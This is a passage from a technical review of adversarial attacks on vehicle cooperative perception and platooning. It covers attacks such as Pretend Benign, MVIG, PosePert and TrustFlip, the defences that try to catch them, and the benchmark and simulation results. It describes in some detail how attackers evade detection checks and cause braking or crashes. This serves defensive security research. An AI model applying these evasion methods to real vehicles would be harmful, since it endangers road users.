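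To be detected, false data must also change the result more than honest data do. Suppose the ego vehicle detects eight cars by itself and an honest collaborator adds three hidden ones. The Jaccard similarity between the results with and without the collaborator is 8/11, or 0.73. An attacker who adds one false car produces a similarity of 8/9, or 0.89, and one who removes one of the eight cars produces 7/8, or 0.88. Any threshold on whole-scene similarity that accepts the honest collaborator therefore accepts both attacks, even if the added or removed car is directly in the ego vehicle's path.

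The high detection rates for ROBOSAC, MADE, the CP-Guard methods and PRBI therefore apply to attackers who cause as many errors as they can, and are weak evidence of how well these defences detect attackers who target one car. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a subtle change in the output could get past their defence, but knew of no attack that worked this way. Researchers have since built attacks that stay within the tolerance of these checks.

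## Benchmark experiments: attacks designed to pass the checks

Shared data are most useful, and hardest to check, where the ego vehicle cannot see. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this verification asymmetry in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*. If an attacker falsifies data only in these areas, ROBOSAC, MADE and similar defences have little to compare the false data with. Other attacks use several attackers, or exploit either the coverage data that vehicles share for defence or the trust that a sender earns by reporting other objects correctly.

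### Errors placed in the blind area

*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called blind-area confusion. The attacker first behaves like a normal collaborator and collects the ego vehicle's feature map. It runs the shared detector on that map alone, then on the map fused with its own. If the detector finds six cars in the ego vehicle's map and nine in the fused map, the three extra cars are in areas the ego vehicle sees poorly.

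The attacker uses these boxes to divide the scene into a confident area and a blind area. Each area starts from the cells that contain its boxes and spreads into neighbouring cells until none are left. If the fused data contain no extra cars, the blind area starts from the cell farthest from the ego vehicle. The attacker then searches for small feature changes that cause errors mostly in the blind area. This search requires the model's weights.

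The paper's defence, also called GCP (guarded collaborative perception), gives disagreements more weight where the ego vehicle is confident. Where the vehicle is not confident, GCP uses a neural network with a memory to reconstruct how objects have moved over recent frames, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of false data. GCP combines the results of the two checks with the same statistical procedure as MADE.

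On V2X-Sim, GCP achieved up to 34.69% higher average precision (AP) than the best earlier defence under blind-area confusion, but only 5% to 8% higher under other attacks. Its largest gain was against an attack designed by its own developers.

*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, by an overlapping team, later repeated the comparison on OPV2V scenes. GCP stopped 28% of blind-area attacks that lasted a single frame and 86% of those that lasted three, so its motion check helps only when there are several frames to compare. CAD, the older defence that compares occupancy maps, stopped 90.5% and 98% respectively, probably because other vehicles' maps cover much of the ego vehicle's blind area.

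### Imitating a helpful collaborator

An honest collaborator confirms what the ego vehicle already detects, resolves uncertain detections and adds hidden objects. Pretend Benign, which Lin and others first published in 2025, copies this behaviour but gives false information wherever the ego vehicle's own detections are uncertain. The attacker divides the scene by the detector's confidence and treats each part differently.

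| Part of the scene | What the attacker does | Largest change per feature value |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle is confident (above 0.7) | Keeps the detection almost intact | 0.1 |
| Ego vehicle is unsure (below 0.3), fused data show an object | Hides the object | 0.5 |
| Ego vehicle is unsure, fused data show nothing | Strengthens the false detection | 0.1 |
| Only the attacker's view and the fused data show an object | Hides the object | 0.5 |
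| Empty background, preferably near the attacker and far from the ego vehicle | Invents an object | 0.3 |

On OPV2V, Pretend Benign lowered AP at an overlap of 0.5 from 0.91 to 0.53, and both ROBOSAC and FLD accepted the attacker every time. The same group had published FLD, which compares feature maps, with the original attack. FLD had rejected every PGD, Carlini-Wagner and *AdvGPS* attack on the same model. On the real recordings of V2V4Real, Pretend Benign passed FLD in 85.7% of cases.

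Much of this success comes from choosing which regions to alter. When the attacker altered random regions with an older method, 36% of attacks passed FLD. Choosing the regions as in the table raised the pass rate to 69%, and giving each region its own goal raised it to 96%. Protecting the ego vehicle's confident detections accounted for the rest of the increase but made the attack slightly less harmful.

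A separate group, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), reproduced the attack in *GLST*. It lowered the AP of the fusion model Where2comm from 0.91 to 0.37, but raised the average number of false boxes per frame from 0.87 to only 2.65, compared with 29.81 under PGD.

A defence that accepts the attacker can also make detection less accurate than having no defence. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one attention-based model under attack had an AP of 0.62 without a defence and 0.46 with ROBOSAC. ROBOSAC probably kept the attacker and dropped honest vehicles whose features had diluted the false ones.

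The original attack is limited in practice because it needs the victim model's weights and, on OPV2V, took more than five seconds to compute the changes for one message.

### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

Tu and colleagues found that feature changes computed on a separately trained network barely affected the victim. TrPB, the transferable version of Pretend Benign, computes these changes on five networks at once. Lin and colleagues combined two encoders with three fusion methods to make six models, then attacked each one using only the other five.

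The five networks often mark different regions as important, so TrPB combines their outputs using a different rule for each purpose. It protects a detection only where all five networks give high confidence. It hides an object if a majority marks it as doubtful but real, and it attacks the remaining doubtful or hidden places if any network selects them. It then searches for a single set of changes that works on all five.

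This search takes even longer than the original attack, so Lin and colleagues moved it offline. In the fast version, RT-TrPB, a small network predicts the regions, and the attacker fills them with patterns from a dictionary built in advance.

| Dataset | AP before | AP under the fast attack | Passed ROBOSAC | Passed FLD | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | 0.91 | 0.61 | 100% | 97.6% | 54 ms |
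| V2XSet | 0.86 | 0.76 | 96.1% | 82.1% | 56 ms |
| V2V4Real | 0.53 | 0.35 | 97.8% | 100% | 40 ms |

The paper's claim that the attack passes both defences at rates near 100% therefore does not hold on V2XSet, where the attack also did the least damage. On OPV2V, the fast attack roughly cancelled the benefit of cooperating. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, it reduced AP to 0.56, about the same as the 0.57 the model scored when the ego vehicle rejected all its collaborators. The original attack reduced AP to 0.42.

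The attacker needs other vehicles' feature maps, but not the victim's weights or any feedback from it. When the attacker had only its own data and the vehicles' positions, 37% of attacks passed FLD, and AP under that defence fell only to 0.82. The networks must also exchange features in a compatible format. The attack weakened when none of the attacker's networks used the victim's encoder.

RT-TrPB's speed is also borderline. It needed 54 milliseconds on OPV2V with a desktop graphics card, while Zhang, Zhang and Mao allow an attacker less than 50 milliseconds to compute and send a message.

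### Checking each sender over time

Lin and colleagues' defence, STTrust, starts with a loose comparison of features that rejects only obvious conflicts. It then compares the objects in a sender's current message with those in its previous one, after correcting for the movement of the ego vehicle and the objects. The attack's objects tend to appear, vanish or jump, unlike real traffic, which changes smoothly. STTrust treats an overlap of at least 0.45 between the two frames as good, 0.30 or less as a strong anomaly, and anything between as a mild one.

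STTrust also keeps a trust score for each sender. A new sender's score starts at 0 and rises by 0.2 with each good frame, and the ego vehicle uses the sender's data only after five good frames in a row. A mild anomaly lowers the score by 0.1 and a strong one by 0.5. One strong anomaly, or two mild ones within 11 observations, suspends the sender until it has sent at least four good frames in a row and its score is back to 0.8. STTrust permanently bans a sender only if nearly all of the last 11 observations are strong anomalies.

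On OPV2V, STTrust rejected 99.9% of messages from the original attack and 95.1% from the fast one. Under the fast attack, it raised AP from 0.61 to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for a defence that removes only the attacker. The feature comparison alone rejected almost none of the attacks.

STTrust accepted only about 70% of honest messages, and fewer in less ideal conditions. Random position errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres reduced the share to 4.4%, heading errors of half a degree reduced it to 0.1%, and losing 10% of data packets reduced it to 58%. Lin and colleagues argue that rejecting badly aligned data is reasonable because the detector could hardly use it anyway. At 0.2 metres of noise, perfect removal of the attacker gave an AP of 0.59, barely above the 0.57 for a car on its own. However, STTrust's 100% rejection of attackers under these position and heading errors means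 little, because it also rejected nearly all honest messages.

The perfect recovery on V2V4Real is also weak evidence. Each scene in that dataset has only two vehicles, so rejecting the attacker leaves the ego vehicle alone, and a defence that refused all cooperation would have scored the same. V2XSet was harder. There the defence raised AP under the fast attack only from 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.83 for a perfect defence.

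### Coverage maps that help the attacker

An attacker also receives the occupancy maps that vehicles exchange under CAD. MVIG, the attack in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, uses these maps to find places where a false car would not conflict with any vehicle's map.

The attacker represents the vehicles as a graph and weights each link by how much one vehicle's map reveals about the other's. A neural network uses the graphs from the last five frames to predict where a false car would be hardest to refute two frames later. Those two frames last 200 milliseconds, which is enough time for the 115 milliseconds of computation. The attacker then alters the features in a 5-by-5-metre square at the chosen spot and moves the false car along a plausible path, stopping if the predicted risk of exposure becomes too high.

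The researchers used the benchmark that Zhang, Jin and colleagues had built for CAD. CAD stopped 83.5% of the older targeted insertions but only 32% of MVIG's, and CAD's false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 9.1%. When the attack persisted for three frames, CAD stopped 100% of the older insertions and 63% of MVIG's. Removing cars gave the attacker less freedom, because the attacker can't choose where a real car is, and CAD still stopped 78% of MVIG's removals.

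Much of the attack's gain comes from its rule for when not to attack. Without that rule, CAD caught 85% of insertions. Adding honest vehicles also helped the defence, with CAD stopping 15% of insertions with one honest vehicle and 32% with two, but only 36% with three.

Keeping the maps secret would help only partly, because the attacker can estimate them from ordinary feature maps with the procedure from blind-area confusion. When the researchers gave the attacker maps with 30% errors, CAD stopped 52% of insertions.

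Choosing carefully where to insert a car made almost no difference against defences that compare whole scenes. ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP stopped between 13% and 17% of MVIG's single-frame insertions and between 12% and 18% of those from older attacks. This agrees with the earlier similarity calculation for one added car.

The paper's mathematical explanation is less convincing than its experiments. It scores the vulnerability of a region R as

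V(R) = H_c(R) − (1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ(R)

where H_c is the uncertainty of the vehicles' combined map, Hᵢ that of vehicle i's own map, and n the number of vehicles. If one vehicle is certain that a spot is free and another is certain that it is occupied, each has an uncertainty of 0 but the combined map is split evenly, so V is 0.69. If all vehicles mark the spot as unknown, they agree and V is 0. Yet the paper's examples show the attack placing false cars in areas that all honest vehicles mark as unknown.

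MVIG has no tested defence so far. The researchers suggest adding noise to the shared maps, reducing their precision, randomising or encrypting what vehicles share, and checking for objects that persist unexpectedly, but they warn that such protection would reduce perception accuracy.

### Several attackers at once

LUCIA bases its trust factors on how far each vehicle's features are from those of the others. This works while attackers are rare. Suppose five vehicles share data, and the distance is 1 between two honest vehicles, 1 between two attackers, and 2 between an attacker and an honest vehicle. A lone attacker's average distance from the others is 2, compared with 1.25 for an honest vehicle. With two attackers, the averages are 1.75 and 1.5. With three, they are 1.5 and 1.75, so the honest vehicles become the outliers.

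He et al. tested Pretend Benign attackers on OPV2V. With two attackers, LUCIA gave honest vehicles an average trust score of 0.68 and malicious ones 0.62, with heavily overlapping ranges.

Their defence, GLST (global-local structural trust), combines three scores. The first is the average distance between feature maps, as in LUCIA. The second measures differences only where the ego vehicle's features are strong but its detector is unsure, which is where Pretend Benign concentrates its changes. The third compares the spatial pattern of a sender's features with the ego vehicle's. GLST scales the sender's attention by the sum of these scores, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With two attackers, the average trust was 0.32 for honest vehicles and 0.02 for malicious ones.

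| Pretend Benign attackers | AP without defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was slightly better against one attacker but ineffective against two or more. GLST's lead over ROBOSAC was small with two or three attackers. He et al. did not test a car that ignores its collaborators, so the 0.67 score with four attackers may come largely from the ego vehicle's own scanner.

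GLST's results may also depend on the fusion model. When Lin and colleagues tested it against a single Pretend Benign attacker on six other models, it recovered at most 17% of the lost AP at an overlap of 0.5 on OPV2V. On the two that fuse features with attention, as Where2comm does, it recovered 0% and 1%. Lin and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

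He and colleagues call the overlap in LUCIA's scores a false consensus, but each of their attackers worked alone. Attackers can also cooperate by sharing their data. In the tests of RT-TrPB, 37% of attacks passed FLD when the attacker used only its own data and the vehicles' positions, and 80% passed when all attackers shared their data.

### One lie among many true reports

MATE's trust scores have a different weakness, which is that many correct reports can outweigh a repeated false one. Suppose a sender correctly reports 20 cars in every frame. After ten honest frames, it also reports one false car in each of the next ten. The simple Bayesian score then counts 401 agreements and 11 disagreements, including the one of each it starts with, which gives 97% trust. Another minute of honest reports beforehand, at ten frames a second, would raise this to 99.9%.

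A long honest record thus keeps the sender's trust score high despite the false car, but correct reports of the other cars in the same frames have almost the same effect. Without any honest frames beforehand, the sender would still have 95% trust. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* focuses on this dilution across objects. Its defence, SABER, keeps MATE's general score but adds a separate record for each suspicious pairing of a sender and an object. In the example, the record for the false car would contain one agreement and 11 disagreements, or 8% trust.

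SABER opens such a record only when a sender repeatedly contradicts the others about an object. Suppose honest vehicles miss a visible car in 10% of frames, and the screening is set to detect senders that miss it in 50%. Each miss adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to a running total, and each correct report subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The total never falls below 0. With a threshold of 5, four misses in a row open a record.

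The record then grows according to how well the sender's reports match the other vehicles' evidence. If the other vehicles give a probability q that the object exists, each observation has a weight proportional to |2q − 1|. At q = 0.05 they are nearly sure there is no car, so a report of one counts heavily against the sender. At q = 0.5 they have no useful evidence, so the report does not count. The sender's lowest record caps its overall trust, so true reports about other cars cannot make up for a low one. A good reputation still helps a little, because each new record starts from the sender's general score.

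The tests used 688 cases from OPV2V with three to five vehicles. The attacker sent honest data for ten frames and then attacked for ten. For attacks that targeted one car, the table gives the share of attackers flagged at the end, followed by the share of honest vehicles flagged.

| Attack | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate fusion, removal by Zhang, Jin and colleagues' method | 4% / 4% | 30% / 28% | 95% / 26% | 86% / 1% |
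| Intermediate fusion, insertion by the same method | 2% / 2% | 27% / 27% | 34% / 21% | 88% / 1% |
| Intermediate fusion, removal by SOMBRA | 5% / 4% | 91% / 3% | 97% / 27% | 86% / 2% |
| Late fusion, removal | – | – | 97% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Late fusion, insertion | – | – | 11% / 10% | 100% / 6% |

ROBOSAC and LUCIA did no better than chance against the more localised attacks, flagging honest vehicles about as often as attackers. MATE caught more removals than SABER but flagged up to a quarter of honest vehicles. Making MATE four times as sensitive to contradictions raised its detection of late-fusion insertions to only 36%, and it then flagged 32% of honest vehicles. The largest advantages in the paper's abstract, 96 percentage points over ROBOSAC and 67 over LUCIA, come from attacks that inserted three false cars.

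SABER depends on excluding a sender's own reports from the evidence used to judge that sender. When the researchers included them, detection at the same threshold fell to 6% for late-fusion removals and to zero for insertions, because the attacker's reports helped confirm its own false car.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has studied a defence can search for changes that fool the detector and also keep the defence's suspicion score low. Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this. They modified Pretend Benign so that its feature changes stayed similar from one frame to the next, and STTrust still rejected at least 98.5% of the attacks. However, STTrust compares detected objects, not feature changes, so a false car that moves steadily along the road, as in MVIG, would be a harder test. Lin and colleagues caution that their result does not extend to every attack of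 this sort.

STTrust rejected every attack when the attacker lied in only some frames, even in just one frame out of five. But with one frame in five attacked, AP at an overlap of 0.7 was 0.78 with the defence and 0.79 without it, so rejecting honest vehicles reduced AP slightly more than the attack did.

He et al. tested GLST against Pretend Benign and PGD, two attacks designed by others, but the attackers did not try to raise their own trust scores. The threat model gives the attacker full access to the perception model. If the attacker also knew GLST's formulas, it could search for perturbations that raise its trust scores, because all three scores are computed directly from the feature maps.

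SABER was tested against attacks that some of its authors had helped design earlier, without SABER in mind. The test conditions also suited it. Every location where the attacker inserted a car was visible to at least two honest vehicles, although a false car in a shared blind area is the harder case. In the removal tests, the attacker kept declaring that the hidden car's location was in its view. SABER does not penalise a sender for missing a car outside its declared view, and the paper excludes attackers who exploit this rule to withhold data.

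An attacker can also evade SABER by stopping before it has enough evidence. Under late fusion, SABER caught every inserted car that lasted ten frames, 27% of those that lasted seven, and 1% of those that lasted five (half a second). The researchers acknowledge that very short attacks, or attacks that keep switching targets, may escape detection, but they did not test switching.

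## Driving simulations: from a false message to unsafe driving

A false box affects driving only if the victim's software acts on it. For example, SABER misses false cars that last half a second or less, but this matters only if half a second is long enough to make a car brake. Driving simulations can test this by running the detector's output through the rest of the driving software. The most informative simulations are closed-loop, so the victim's braking or steering changes the simulated scene that its sensors measure next.

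### How later steps shrink or enlarge an error

In modular driving software, a separate program handles each step. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object and estimates its speed. A predictor extends each path a few seconds into the future. A planner then chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of those objects.

Trackers usually rely on a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate only part of the way towards each new measurement. If it moves 30% of the way, a single box half a metre out of place shifts the estimate by 15 centimetres, and the next correct box reduces the error to about 10 centimetres.

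Several errors in the same direction look like movement. Suppose a car in the next lane appears 17 centimetres closer in one frame, 33 in the next and 50 in the third. The car seems to have moved half a metre sideways in 0.3 seconds, or about 1.7 metres per second. A predictor that continued this motion for two seconds would place the car 3.3 metres to the side, almost a full lane width. A tracker would accept only part of this movement, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that shifts of up to half a metre per frame produced about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which the predictor enlarged to an average of 3 to 5 metres.

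The position of the error matters as much as its size. Attacks that falsify data only in the victim's blind area are hard to detect, but blind areas tend to be far away or several lanes over. In a typical example of the Pretend Benign attack, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. Objects close to the victim affect its driving most, but its own scanner also measures them.

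### Moving a real car by half a metre

PosePert, an attack that Zhang, Zhang and Mao published in May 2026, avoids this trade-off by shifting the apparent position of a real car that the victim can see. A "move-in" attack makes a car in the next lane appear to move towards the victim's lane, so the victim brakes for a lane change that never happens. A "move-out" attack makes a real obstacle appear to be out of the victim's path, so the victim brakes late or not at all.

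The attacker calculates how laser beams would strike the car at the false position, encodes the result and uses it to replace its own features there. To outweigh the honest vehicles' features, the attacker multiplies the false ones by 1.2 to 3, depending on the model. Much larger factors distort the bounding box. A small neural network, trained in advance on the attacker's copy of the model, then adjusts the features for the positions of the other vehicles. The computation takes 36 milliseconds per frame and does not require the other vehicles' feature maps.

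In single-frame tests on OPV2V, the attacker used PosePert to try to shift a car's detected position by 0.5 to 2 metres in a random direction. The detected box overlapped the false position by more than 0.5 in 75% of cases on AttFusion, 93% on CoBEVT and 94% on V2VNet. On the real recordings of V2X-Real, the rate was 76%. Some of these cases would probably count as successes without any attack, because a false position half a metre away still overlaps the true one. An older attack that left the average overlap almost unchanged still counted as successful in 9% to 15% of the simulated cases. At a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, PosePert succeeded in 34% to 57% of cases.

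The researchers then attacked three frames in each of 102 simulated driving scenes, with shifts of up to half a metre per frame. After each frame, the attacker updated its plan using its own prediction model. The researchers called a result dangerous if the predicted path of the shifted car came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in typical driving software. Without an attack, the closest predicted approach was usually about 4.6 metres.

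When the attacker knew the victim's predictor, 25% to 46% of the simulated scenes became dangerous. When the victim used a different predictor, Trajectron++, the rate rose to between 38% and 50%, because that model extrapolates small position errors more aggressively. On the real recordings, the rate was only 7% to 11%. The "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract therefore applies to the most vulnerable combination of simulated scenes and software.

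### Why existing checks miss the shift

CAD, the defence based on occupancy maps, flags a box if it covers too much road that another vehicle has marked as free. A fabricated car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 8 square metres. Shifting the same car half a metre sideways covers only 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres of new space, and shifting it half a metre forwards covers only 2 × 0.5 = 1 square metre.

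Zhang, Zhang and Mao give CAD's threshold as about 2.7 square metres, so both shifts would go undetected. Their appendix gives 1.7 square metres instead, and at that value a full half-metre sideways shift would trigger the check. When measured, however, CAD flagged only 4.6% of attacks with shifts below half a metre, about the same as its 5% false positive rate.

Defences that compare whole feature maps have even less evidence of the attack, because it changes about 50 of the map's 140,000 locations. LUCIA's average trust in the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. In the driving scenes, no existing defence in the comparison detected more than about 13% of attacks.

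PoseGuard, the researchers' own defence, checks one object at a time. It first selects the objects that could affect the victim's driving. For each one, it compares the box from the fused data with the box from the victim's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the vehicles' features inside that box only, so that the rest of the map no longer dilutes the attacker's changes. At a false positive rate of 5%, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in the simulated driving scenes and about half of those in the real recordings. These rates assume that the first two steps always select the right object.

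PoseGuard mainly detects the amplified features. When the attacker left them at normal strength, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of the single-frame attacks on OPV2V, and 42% to 68% of attempts still moved the box as intended. On the real recordings, amplification alone raised the success rate from 58% to 59% and PoseGuard's detection rate from 9% to 68%, so an attacker who expected PoseGuard would have little reason to amplify the features there.

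### PosePert in a closed loop

A recorded scene cannot show whether the victim would brake, so Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran PosePert in the CARLA simulator, with the attacker as the victim's only collaborator. The victim used AttFusion for detection, along with a standard tracker, a prediction model and adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down for traffic ahead.

In the move-in tests, the victim braked for no reason on 9 of 12 roads, losing an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In the move-out tests, where a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, the victim braked later than it should have in 4 of 10 runs, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Some of these runs ended in collisions, including two at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 runs.

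With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95% for the result of 9 out of 12, and from 12% to 74% for 4 out of 10. The attacker also searched for roads where the attack worked, so the roads were not a random sample, and some of them did not produce braking when the researchers repeated the run. The victim drove at only about 22 kilometres an hour, so the tests don't show what would happen at motorway speeds, where sudden braking is more dangerous for the cars behind.

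The failed attempts show how the later steps can stop an error. In one recorded scene, the tracker absorbed a small shift almost completely. In another, the target was crossing the victim's path at a right angle, so its predicted path led away from the victim regardless of the shift. In CARLA, one false lane change got through both the tracker and the predictor, but the target was too far ahead for the cruise control to react. In a move-out run, the obstacle reappeared in the lane because the attacker altered only every second frame.

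### TrustFlip: making an honest car look dishonest

Attackers can turn a check that closely examines single objects against honest vehicles. Liu, Wang and colleagues show this with TrustFlip, the attack described earlier in which a physical object makes an honest car disagree with the others. They tested three shapes: a car body with a reshaped rear, an ordinary car with a small panel mounted behind it, and two parallel boards with a hollow space between them. The boards look like a car from the side, but from directly behind, laser beams pass between them and hit the road.

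The table shows how often each defence penalised the targeted honest car in simulated OPV2V scenes. For each defence, it gives the combination of shape and detector that worked best for the attacker.

| Defence | With an ordinary car | With the TrustFlip object | TrustFlip object, with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 13% | 88% | 29% |
| MADE | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| CAD | – | 51% | 1% |
| LUCIA | 37% | 57% | 10% |

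ROBOSAC rarely penalised the honest car because it compares whole scenes, so one disputed object affects the result as little as one inserted car does. Liu, Wang and colleagues see this as a general dilemma, since the defences that react most strongly to one false object are also the easiest to turn against an honest vehicle. They did not test PoseGuard, which is more sensitive to single objects than any defence they tested.

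With their countermeasure, TrustReflect, each car runs the defence on its own data and marks doubtful areas as uncertain. Other vehicles exclude those areas when judging whether to trust the car. A dishonest car gains little by marking its false data as uncertain, because the others also stop using data from the marked areas. But it could withhold true data this way without losing trust.

The object harmed detection modestly, lowering average precision by at most 6.0 percentage points. This largest drop came with LUCIA on AttFusion, where the share of cases in which LUCIA penalised the honest car rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%. Lost trust can therefore explain little of the drop, and the detectors probably missed the strange object itself more often. The tests used recorded scenes and scans of stationary prototypes, so they do not show whether a car would drive less safely.

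### Platoons that receive false messages

In a platoon, a false message reaches the controller directly, without a tracker or predictor in between. The effect depends on which values the controller gets by radio and which it gets from the car's own sensors. *Investigating Attacks on Vehicular Platooning and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Kalogiannis, 2021) compared four controllers in a simulation that combined traffic, radio messages and sensor noise. The platoons had six cars, or seven when another car joined, and drove at 50 to 150 km/h. The attacker was either the leader or the third car.

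The table gives the share of tests that ended in a crash. The middle columns cover the simplest version of each attack on a single value. In the last column, the attacker falsified position, speed and acceleration together so that the values looked consistent.

| Controller | Target gap | False position | False speed | False acceleration | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | 5 m | 0% | 99% | 70% | 100% |
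| Ploeg | 0.5 s | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Consensus | 0.8 s | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0–25% |
| Flatbed | 5 m | 0% | 22% | 11% | 25–100% |

Ploeg's controller uses only one radio value, the acceleration of the car ahead, and measures the rest by radar. False positions and speeds alone therefore have no effect on it, but false accelerations do, as the gap-error formula for this type of control law predicts. With the Consensus controller, which uses reported positions, cars crashed in every test where the position error kept growing, but in only 56% of those where the error stayed between −10 and +40 metres. Flatbed relies heavily on the leader's speed, so its cars are most exposed to a leader that sends false messages.

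The percentages depend on the mix of attacks, and some of the false values were easy to recognise, such as accelerations of 30 metres per second squared, about three times what a car can achieve even when braking hard. However, Ploeg's platoons also crashed in every test where the false acceleration changed gradually between −10 and +10 metres per second squared.

Attacks are especially risky while a car is joining or leaving a platoon. When a new car wants to join, the car behind the chosen spot falls back to make room. If the attacker then sends consistent false data, the new car abandons the attempt, and the car that made room speeds up over a longer distance before it hits the car ahead. With Ploeg's controller, the speed difference on impact was 70 to 95 km/h, 20 to 30 km/h more than in the same attack on a platoon that no car was joining.

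The results also depend on the type of car. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025) simulated platoons in which compromised cars kept a constant speed regardless of traffic. Cars with combustion engines collided earlier than electric cars, despite keeping larger gaps, because they could not accelerate as quickly when conditions changed.

*Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) adds a machine-learning detector to a conventional controller that uses a Kalman filter. It simulates a car that follows another while an attacker adds a constant amount to its speed readings. The filter alone is poorly suited to this attack because it assumes that errors average out over time, and a constant error does not. The simulation has only two cars, so it cannot show how the detector would affect a platoon.

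### Falling back to radar

A car that stops using radio data can follow the car ahead by radar alone, but it needs a longer gap. Cruise control without radio data typically uses a time gap of at least one second. In the earlier example of a car at 90 kilometres an hour, raising the time gap from half a second to 1.2 seconds increases the distance from 15.5 to 33 metres.

If each car is 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry 4,500 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 2,400 at the longer one. A follower that drives 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead needs almost nine seconds to open the additional 17.5 metres, and until then it has neither the radio data nor the longer gap. If every follower in a ten-car platoon falls back, the last car ends up more than 150 metres further behind the leader.

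An attacker who can trigger a false alarm can therefore break up a platoon without causing a crash. Switching also protects the car only if the detector reacts in time. Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, designed a controller that remains safe even if it never detects the attack. It adds a term based on the radio data to a radar-based controller, but limits how strongly that term can act in each situation. Even the worst falsely reported acceleration then cannot put the car in a state where braking would no longer prevent a collision. An undetected attack can still make the platoon less efficient.

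When the detector raises an alarm, the car switches to the radar-based controller, and the platoon can rearrange itself to isolate the compromised car. Lyons and colleagues say their radar-based mode can also hold an arbitrarily short fixed distance, which would avoid most of the loss in road capacity. This requires every car to know the platoon's agreed speed, and the calculation assumes that all cars accelerate and brake equally well.

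The researchers describe equal braking as a simplification, not a strict requirement, but unequal braking would need longer gaps. From 90 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 39 metres, while one that brakes at 6 takes 52. If the weaker car follows the stronger one, the gap must be at least 13 metres, even if both start to brake at the same instant. The largest fuel savings, however, come at gaps of 5 to 10 metres. The group also tested the method on four small robot cars.

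### Junctions and merging lanes

Radar can replace radio data in a platoon because the next car is directly ahead. At a merge or a junction without traffic lights, a car also has to make room for vehicles on other roads, which its sensors may not reach. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a design in which a roadside unit coordinates the traffic. The unit lists the approaching cars in order of arrival and sends each one the data of the cars it must avoid. Each car then calculates its own acceleration to save time and energy while obeying the safety rule

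z ≥ φv + δ

where z is the distance to the other car, v the car's own speed, φ a reaction time of 1.8 seconds and δ a minimum distance of 3.74 metres. At 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, the car must keep a distance of at least 30.7 metres.

The attacker can register a car that does not exist. In one simulation, the fake car drove unusually slowly. Because the roadside unit orders cars from all roads in one list, traffic built up behind the fake car and on other roads. In another simulation, the fake car accelerated as hard as possible and passed through the real car ahead of it. The car behind kept its distance from the fake car rather than the real one, and the two real cars collided.

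The attacker can also alter the data from real cars. A constant error in the position, speed and acceleration of one car caused a collision at a roundabout. In a third type of attack, the data arrived three seconds late. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 45 metres in that time. If the true distance between two cars is 35 metres, the old data place the car ahead 10 metres behind the following car. In the simulation, the following car braked sharply, and so did the cars behind it.

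These results show weaknesses in the coordination rule, but they don't show how likely such crashes would be. The simulated cars relied on the roadside unit's data even for the car directly ahead, which a real car could track by radar. The simulations also assumed a perfect radio link except during attacks.

Ahmad and colleagues identify two missing safeguards: a way to change the order of the cars when one of them holds up the others, and a measure of how smoothly traffic flows from each road. A trust score, like the ones that MATE and SABER keep for perception, could support the first. The roadside unit could let other cars go ahead of one whose reports don't match what cameras or other vehicles detect. But other cars should still keep a safe distance from a car with a low score, because it might be real. A controller that ignored every distrusted car would let an attacker cause a crash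 by making an honest car look suspicious, much as TrustFlip does.

### Whole road networks

Most of these simulations involve a few cars. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 sent false messages and another 150 adjusted their speed to the messages they received. The attack library contains 76 types of false message in nine groups, including false speeds, replayed messages and vehicles that do not exist.

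False speed and motion data had the clearest effect, raising the number of collisions from 66 to 105. The other groups of attacks changed the total by between −6 and +10, and all the attacks combined left it at 66. A count of 66 can easily vary by eight or so by chance, and the researchers ran each case only once, with the same random seed. The increase to 105 is too large to dismiss as chance, but the smaller changes are not evidence of an effect.

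The simulated traffic was artificial enough that 66 collisions happened without an attack. The researchers had switched off the simulator's safe-speed rule for the cars that followed messages. In one crash, a stationary car reported a speed of 166 kilometres an hour, and the car behind it accelerated and hit it two seconds later. Radar would have detected that the car ahead was not moving. The collision counts therefore apply to cars that rely entirely on radio messages.

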